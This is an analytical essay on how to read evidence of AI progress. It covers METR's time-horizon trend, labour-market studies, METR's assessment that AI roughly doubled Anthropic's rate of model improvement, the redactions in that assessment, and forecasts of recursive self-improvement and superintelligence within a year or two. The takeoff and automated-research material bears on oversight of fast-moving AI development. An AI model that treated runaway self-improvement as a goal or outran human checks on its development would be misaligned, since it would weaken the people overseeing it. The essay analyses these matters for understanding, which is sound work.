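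The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and diffusion, in which organisations change around them. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades because people and institutions change slowly. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have had this experience have good reason to test the next tool for longer.

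AI has advantages that electricity lacked. It reaches customers through computers and networks they already own, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this adoption, which can be fast while diffusion stays slow, as when a firm pays for an AI assistant for every employee but doesn't change anyone's job.

A better objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would need little reorganisation. Companies already know how to bring in remote workers, give them access to files and check their early results, and an AI that could learn the job in the same way would fit into those procedures. But it would have to pick up context and earn trust, and METR's trials and OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is still weak at both. The argument for slow diffusion therefore depends partly on AI's present limits and will weaken if agents overcome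 them.

AI is also unlikely to spread at the same speed in every field. Software work is already digital, and programmers can usually undo a mistake easily. By October, OpenAI's researchers were running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day, 11 times as much as in May. Mistakes in hospitals and courts can do much more harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is more plausible there.

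### What the labour studies find

In April 2026, evidence that AI was destroying jobs outside the technology industry was still only anecdotal, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. Studies later in the year found signs of an effect on young workers in some countries, but no general job loss.

The largest reported effect is from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap of that size can exist without showing in national employment. If these young workers make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall is less than 0.4% of all jobs. Some may also have found other work, which would make the total loss smaller.

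*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Both can be true because firms can cut hiring long before they dismiss anyone. If a firm normally replaces 10% of its staff each year and cuts that hiring by a fifth, its headcount falls by only 2% in the first year.

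The Canadian evidence suggests that AI does not explain every fall in youth hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people were also being hired less in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy. The American and French studies partly account for wider causes by comparing jobs with more and less exposure to AI, but the more exposed jobs may differ in other ways. For example, many are in technology companies, which hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

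These results could reflect an early effect of AI on recruitment in a few occupations, or an ordinary downturn that happened to hit those occupations harder. An AI effect would be more likely if the gap keeps growing after hiring recovers elsewhere.

### How far missing effects should lower belief in the trend

The lack of large economic effects is evidence about whether the capability METR measured will eventually transform work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. The strength of that evidence depends on how soon effects should have appeared if the capability were going to transform work.

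Suppose someone gives the claim a 70% chance. If it is false, there will be no large effects however long people wait. If it is true, the effects arrive after a lag with a median of m years, and the chance of having seen none after t years is roughly

x = 2^(−t/m)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true then falls to

0.7x / (0.7x + 0.3)

| Median lag expected | After 2 years without effects | After 5 years | After 10 years |
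|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 29% | 7% |
| 5 years | 64% | 54% | 37% |
| 10 years | 67% | 62% | 54% |

The first model with a one-hour horizon came out in February 2025, so the two-year column roughly matches the present. Someone who began with 70% confidence should lower it only to 67% if they expected a ten-year lag, but to 54% if they expected large effects within two years. Anyone who was certain of mass unemployment by the end of 2026 was wrong.

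The formula also assumes that effects are equally likely to begin in any year. Electricity had little effect on productivity for decades and then a large one. If AI follows that pattern, an early absence of effects means even less than the table suggests.

If the large effects a forecaster predicted have not appeared, that counts against the forecast unless the forecaster stated the expected lag in advance. If a forecaster predicts large effects in two years and adds another two years each time they fail to appear, no evidence could count against the prediction.

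Evidence that arrives sooner can justify larger changes of mind. Suppose the same person was 70% confident, before METR's first developer trial, that AI was on course to transform work. Suppose they also thought the trial had a 10% chance of finding a slowdown if they were right and a 50% chance if they were wrong. The slowdown it found should have cut their confidence to 32%, a far larger drop than two years of unchanged national statistics would justify. Later signs of a speed-up should have raised their confidence again, though by less, because METR could not measure the speed-up well.

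## Weighing early signs that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's developer trials measured whether AI saves time on ordinary software projects. The same savings can have a larger effect at an AI company, because one of its projects is the next AI model. If a model helps researchers finish its successor sooner, and the successor helps them even more, progress keeps getting faster.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its strict sense as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human involvement. AI can speed up research long before that point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 account of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes a scenario in which a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and later systems do 2%, 5% and then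 50%. Each increase shortens the wait for the next. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research produces many years of progress in months.

Research acceleration is how much faster AI models improve because AI helps to develop them. Even modest acceleration leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away without acceleration, and a safeguard against it takes 18 months to put in place. A government that starts now will finish with six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the capability arrives in one year, six months before the safeguard is ready.

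### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, and it included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

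The list of data that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi covers test scores, training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also provided internal documents about research agents had done on their own, but in a few cases it withheld information as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

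Three of those models had finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have included them in a trend, because outsiders learn what a model can do only when a company releases it or publishes its results. Before then, the company's researchers may already be using the model to build the next one.

METR reached three main conclusions:

- Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about two years of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year.
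- Taking all the evidence together, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, but not everyone.
- AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it.

The 80% is a share of the increase in speed. If progress now runs at twice the old rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). This matches the figure the AI Futures Project used when it revised its timelines.

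METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

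The assessment also allowed a check on Anthropic's public claims. In August, the company had reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator stood at 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the threshold might already have been crossed, as Anthropic later said it had been. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

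### How firm the twofold estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions needed to combine many tests into an index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version of the analysis gave a figure near two. The low end is therefore possible, but few of METR's variants support it.

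Including models from every developer reduces the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case 1.9 overstates how much the leading edge of AI has sped up. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Rodriguez describes how the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4 by a different route. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which can look like a faster trend. Suppose the index had been rising ten points a year and then rose 19 in one year. If five of those points came from the jump, the other 14 would be 1.4 times the old rate.

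Results from Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. These results don't rule out Ord's combination of a jump and a moderately faster trend. Another year of results would help distinguish Ord's reading from METR's, since on the same invented scale Ord's predicts another 14 points and METR's predicts 19.

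The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, tried to partially check METR's result with public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced by it.

These figures all concern tasks with checkable answers, so they could overstate the improvement in research as a whole. But METR also points out that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world, so the figures could instead understate it. Mathematics scores, for example, had not started rising much faster even while AI was solving famous open problems.

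### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause progress to speed up. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but only at its earlier rate, which can't explain the change.

Causes other than AI remain possible, and they have a recent precedent. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had already sped up in early 2024, long before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which it found had jumped ahead of other models and begun to improve two to three times as fast. An acceleration can therefore last well over a year without AI doing the research.

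Popst, in a forum comment before METR's assessment, argued that companies were scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low base. *METR Time Horizons* gave much the same reason for expecting the fast trend to slow. Spending has also been rising faster. Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. That money can pay for more staff, data, experiments and larger training runs. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

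METR accepts part of this argument and thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports METR's view that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. This is persuasive for any single event, but less so for spending that keeps growing faster. Readers also can't see all the evidence METR used to compare the explanations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

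Two facts suggest that AI helped cause the acceleration. It began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish also rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising. The timing is weaker evidence because it concerns late 2025, when METR thinks other causes mattered most. AI's growing share of the work is better evidence, since it could explain why the acceleration lasted.

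The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest for someone outside Anthropic. Some of it shows that progress sped up but is little help in identifying the cause.

| Evidence | That progress sped up | That AI is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores, with unreleased models | Strong, though the size is uncertain | Almost none |
| METR's judgement of the redacted evidence | Moderate, and impossible to check | Moderate, and impossible to check |
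| Training compute records | None | Moderate, because they rule out a rival cause |
| Claude's share of research work | Weak | Moderate |
| Interviews with researchers | Weak | Weak |
| Amount of code written | Weak | Weak |
| Staff polls on productivity | Very weak | Very weak |

METR's own staff would probably give the most weight to the redacted evidence. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has pointed out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The scores are prominent in the public version because Anthropic allowed METR to publish them.

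### Why twelvefold productivity counts for little

The assessment includes results from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

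People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A quick vote among colleagues is weaker evidence than that survey.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

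In a post, Kwa examined what Anthropic's figures imply for research. He stressed that the modelling assumptions were his own and that others at METR disagreed. He argued that bottlenecks limit the overall gain, because research includes work besides coding, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. The same limit applies to any job that AI speeds up only in part.

Readers of the post discussed a strict version, in which every advance needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding originally took a share s of researchers' time, and AI makes it k times as fast, then research as a whole speeds up by

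1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding took up half of research time and is now eight times as fast, research is about 1.8 times as fast. If coding became instantaneous, research would be only twice as fast.

Under this strict version, the amount of code could also at most double, so Anthropic's eightfold rise doesn't fit. Either coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time, which seems too high for research, or engineers now write a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. One commenter on the post described something like the second case, saying their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Some of those experiments will be valuable, but they were the ones people had been most willing to skip.

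Training runs are another bottleneck. Suppose that half the time between one model and the next depends on how fast staff work and the other half is spent waiting for runs to finish. Even if staff really were 12 times as productive, new models would arrive only 1.85 times as fast. At the sixfold productivity they reported earlier, models would arrive 1.71 times as fast. Doubling productivity from that level would therefore speed up progress by only 8%, so the polls are weak evidence of research acceleration even if the answers are accurate.

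*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. It was written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

But a bottleneck lasts only while AI can't do the work that causes it. If people still do half of the work at the old speed, research can be at most twice as fast, but if they do only a tenth of it, research can be up to ten times as fast. Kwa's argument is a good reason to discount reports of large gains in coding, but it doesn't follow that research acceleration will stay small.

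### Whether runaway progress is close

Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On his blog, thezvi, he also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong to expect AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

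These forecasts hold only if progress keeps accelerating after it reaches twice the old rate. If two years' worth of progress at the old rate takes 12 months, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, Anthropic will make eight years' worth of progress in under two years. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, the same progress will take four years.

The strongest support for the faster path is that METR looked for limits on compute, data and improvements to methods, and found none likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and said it was not confident in the result. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, with only early signs of fully autonomous research. Automation rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the work, but extending that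 trend assumes that the rest is no harder to automate, and companies naturally hand over the easiest parts first. It is a serious possibility that progress is accelerating, but one year of data can't establish it.

Other readers think the public evidence is too limited to support a firm view. Brinsa argues that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it, and METR agrees that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. This criticism applies most to the 80% attributed to AI and to the missing bottlenecks, because the reasoning behind both is mostly hidden. It applies less to the acceleration, which METR could support with published scores and outsiders can partly check.

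Anthropic's choice of what to redact could in principle have given the public a distorted picture. The company was preparing to sell shares, and evidence of fast progress might have appealed to investors. But METR drew its own conclusions, and Anthropic's public account in August had understated the acceleration.

### How two readers can both be right to disagree

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what people believed beforehand. Consider the claim that AI makes Anthropic's progress at least 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting what it did if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, perhaps because of a one-off jump that looked like a trend. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

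new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.2)

A doubtful reader who began at 10% had odds of 1 to 9. After the report the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. A reader who began at 90% had odds of 9 to 1, which become 36 to 1, or 97%. Both readers correctly multiplied their odds by four, but the first still thinks the claim is probably false, while the second is almost certain it is true. The second reader's probability rose by only seven points, much as Mowshowitz reported making only minor updates because he had already made the major ones.

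Readers can also disagree about how much the report should count. Someone who thinks METR had a 40% chance of reaching the same result even if the claim were false should only double their odds, which would take them from 10% to 18%. Access to the redacted evidence could settle that disagreement, but only more evidence would narrow the gap between 31% and 97%. Two more independent reports as strong as the first would bring the doubtful reader from 31% to 88%. A second analysis of the same Anthropic data would not be independent, but a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google largely would be if the claim were about leading AI companies in general.

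## How the press, the public and investors read the charts

Few people read METR's reports in full. Most learn about AI progress from a news story, a social media post or a jump in share prices, and simplifying a measurement can change its meaning. MIT Technology Review called METR's time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and The Indian Express repeated the phrase in its April 2026 article on the chart.

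### Common misreadings of the time horizon

That article makes two common mistakes. One is to treat the horizon as a running time, by presenting the chart as showing how long an AI agent can work before it gets stuck. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, read the chart similarly in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 post, where he predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that AI usually finishes the tasks much faster than people do. An agent can also run all night and produce nothing useful, so a long run isn't evidence of a long horizon.

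The Indian Express also reported that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" was doubling every seven months. METR's main figure is for 50% success, so the model fails as often as it succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Its horizon at 80% was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Even at 80%, a model fails one task in five, which few employers would call reliable. The mistake affects the reported task length much more than the doubling time, because 80% horizons have doubled at about the same rate.

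Many readers also apply software results to work in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in their 2025 critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, that none of the social media posts they had seen considered whether the trend might be specific to software. Kwa, for example, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Even within office work, METR's tasks are unusually tidy. According to Second Thoughts, the longer ones averaged 3.2 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

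In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a Sky News report, described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) took this reading much further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where they extended METR's seven-month doubling trend for 80% success and concluded that by 2030 AI would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

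The arithmetic is sound, since 5,000-fold growth takes 12.3 doublings, or about seven years from GPT-4's release. But the 5,000-fold growth is in the length of software tasks. GPT-4's 80% horizon was about one minute, so the forecast is that a model in 2030 will succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. That would be remarkable, but readers can picture it and later check whether it happened.

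Other figures in the same paper show how much the multiple depends on the scale. If AI in 2030 is 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, then GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But on a framework that covers ten kinds of mental ability, O'Neill and colleagues report a score of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, about twice as high. They warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

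Horizons also tend to reach the public as single numbers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus wrote that the horizon was up to 16 hours, with caveats about the success rate and the restriction to software, but left out METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are slightly more reliable than the individual estimates, because the models all tend to struggle with the same tasks.

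The Sky News report did mention the uncertainty. Joel Becker of METR told Sky that his team was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, after an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a very wide interval. The report then concluded that progress could just as easily be slowing down, which goes too far. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, it would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, when Opus 4.6 came out. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, was above that old trend.

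### Exponential growth bias

Some misreadings come from exponential growth bias, which psychologists studied long before AI. People asked to continue an exponential series usually guess far too low, because they tend to extend it in something closer to a straight line.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value several years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value after five more years is about 22,000. Someone who instead adds the latest yearly rise of 93 five times gets 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They did badly with both graphs and numbers. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved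 their answers.

The bias also appears in decisions about money. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, said how much they would expect to repay in total, and then said what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 will probably answer 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays down the debt every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Almost everyone answered too low. Households with a larger bias also borrowed more and saved less than less biased households with similar incomes and education. This correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the difference, but it suggests that the bias matters outside the laboratory.

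The pandemic let researchers study the bias while the growth was happening. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020. In the first, the 537 participants tended to think the virus was spreading at a steady, linear pace. In the other two, with 582 and 526 participants, instructions to avoid this mistake improved people's estimates and increased their support for social distancing. These findings are more encouraging than the 1975 result, perhaps because the instructions concerned one familiar case.

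Wording also affects how well people understand exponential growth. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked participants about an outbreak of 974 cases growing by 26% a day. It would reach about a million cases in 30 days, or about 13,000 if growth slowed to 9% a day. Most participants greatly underestimated how many cases the slower growth would avoid. They did better when given doubling times instead of percentages, and the median answer was correct when they were asked how much time a measure would gain. A doubling time is therefore a good way to report AI progress. "Doubles every four months" is easier to use correctly than "grows 19% a month", although the two are equivalent.

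The chart's logarithmic axis can confuse readers. Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the same COVID deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, then asked in which of two weeks more people had died. On the linear scale 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% on the logarithmic one. People who saw the logarithmic chart also made worse predictions and reported different policy preferences. A Canadian experiment by Semra Sevi and colleagues found no effect on support for confinement, so the evidence that the axis changes political views is mixed, though the evidence that it confuses people is stronger. One reader who commented on Marcus's post claimed that METR's results would look like steady, modest gains on a linear axis, when in fact they would curve steeply upward.

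The researchers set the growth rate in these experiments, so the questions have a right answer. AI's future growth rate is unknown, and a low forecast is a mistake only if the growth continues. The bias may also explain less of the public's caution than it appears to. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. The longest 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months at the slow rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

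Extending the record in a straight line would have given an earlier date than the public's. OpenAI's best model had an 80% horizon of 31 minutes in November 2025, so the record had risen by about an hour in five months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2029. Many of the people who answered 2037 had probably never seen the data, or didn't believe the trend would continue.

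### Whether AI in 2026 resembles COVID in early 2020

People who believe that the public is underestimating AI often compare the present with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Schrittwieser likened talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to COVID-19, when politicians and journalists kept discounting a pandemic that the trend already made obvious. In *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay that spread widely in February, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020 and wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID.

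Both men had reasons to be confident. AI was already doing most of the technical work in Shumer's job. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast came true early if a 50% success rate is enough. Both men also work for companies that sell AI.

The comparison is weakest on what drives the growth. An epidemic grows because each infected person infects others. If each case leads to R new ones after g days, the number of cases doubles every

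g × ln 2 / ln R days

Early estimates for COVID were typically that each infected person infected 2.5 others (R) and that five days passed between one infection and the next, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 days. Epidemiologists could estimate both numbers by tracing individual patients, without looking at the curve of total cases. They also knew that fewer contacts or fewer people left to infect would stop the growth. *how to predict ai wrong* (2024) argues that the way to forecast COVID was to work out from early outbreaks how contagious the virus was and how likely the world was to contain it.

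AI has no measured equivalent of R. The trend in AI capability depends on how much companies spend, what their researchers discover and how long both continue. The closest equivalent would be AI speeding up its own development, which METR has begun to measure at one company. But the trend had already run for years before that could have had much effect.

The two cases also differ in how growth becomes harm. Early in 2020, epidemiologists estimated that roughly 1% of infected people would die, so a million infections meant about 10,000 deaths a few weeks later. No similar estimate converts a 16-hour time horizon into a number of lost jobs or successful cyberattacks.

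In *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply to Shumer, John Coogan objects that COVID infections followed a logistic curve and eventually levelled off. This is true but not very reassuring, since millions of people had died by then. He argues more convincingly that anyone could catch the virus, whereas AI will affect some jobs much sooner than others. Patients still want a human surgeon, for example. Coogan therefore saw no reason for people whose work is far from software to make drastic changes in February 2026. The ten months since then support him, because studies of employment still find no general job loss from AI, whereas COVID changed daily life within weeks of Shumer's reference date.

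The comparison with COVID does hold for timing. Deaths came about three weeks after infection, and at 3.8 days per doubling, infections could grow about 46-fold in that time. Deaths therefore reflected the much smaller epidemic of three weeks earlier. Becker made a similar point about AI to Coast FM, saying that economic statistics describe what happened some months ago, while much of the progress in software was very recent.

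### The opposite complaint

Marcus thinks many people are too frightened. After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, he described a wave of panic on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all the tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He also thought much of the recent progress came from tools that run and check code, which would help less in fields where nobody can check an answer mechanically.

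He calls the belief that doublings will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby may double its weight in four months but will not keep doubling at that rate. One of his examples is a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion of revenue in 2030.

The baby and the virus are poor comparisons because we have no earlier AI from which to learn when this one will level off. We know when babies stop growing because we have seen billions of them grow up. Marcus is certainly right that the doublings must end, but he gave no date, and Kinniment and colleagues found them continuing six months later. His argument is much stronger against the idea that Mythos was about to replace most workers. That would require AI to be reliable at many kinds of work, and METR's chart provides no evidence that it is.

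### What Anthropic staff, experts and the public expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and, through the polling firm Morning Consult, to 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers. The table also includes a survey result on scientific studies, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

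| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to carry out a scientific study by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 (average) | 28% of workers' hours | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

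The public and staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought it could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

Experience with AI explains part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never used it. But Americans in technical jobs who used AI regularly expected it to do 40% of their work, compared with the 75% that Anthropic's staff expected. The staff use newer models and work in a company organised around them. They also chose to work there, and their employer benefits if people believe in AI's future.

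The way the survey handled uncertain answers also widened the gap slightly. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, explains that the public could answer "don't know" and that the analysis left out the 12% to 21% of respondents who did so, depending on the question. Counting them would reduce the 39% for a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

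Sacher and colleagues then put each person's answers into an economic model. According to the same summary, the median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Differences in how much time people thought AI saves contributed most to that gap. American growth has averaged about 2% a year in recent decades, so even the public's answers imply growth more than twice as fast, though the survey asked about tasks, not growth.

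In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. Yet NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% of Anthropic's staff expected the company to have more employees within a year. They evidently didn't think the company would soon need fewer people, even with AI doing most of today's work.

The errors Todd found in past forecasts support the staff's view of capability, but the lack of large effects on jobs and output so far supports the public's view of the economy. The 91% figure for a Nobel-level discovery is therefore easier to believe than the forecast of 17.1% growth.

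The public has also been slow to revise its views. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

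Despite this slowness, Americans are concerned about AI's effects. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll that 63% of Americans thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine or would within five years. Only 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state.

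Experts and the public differ most on whether AI's effects will be good. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on people's jobs. Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* reports figures of 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. These answers are weak evidence of whether people believe the charts, because someone who expects AI to improve very quickly may dread it for that reason.

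### Data centres as a bet on the trend

Investors bet money on their reading of the trend. The Indian Express compares METR's chart with Moore's Law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, and with the slides on internet growth that the analyst Mary Meeker presented during the dot-com boom. Investors can lose money even when such a trend continues. Internet use kept growing, but the Nasdaq share index fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002 because investors had paid too much for growth that took longer than they expected to become profit.

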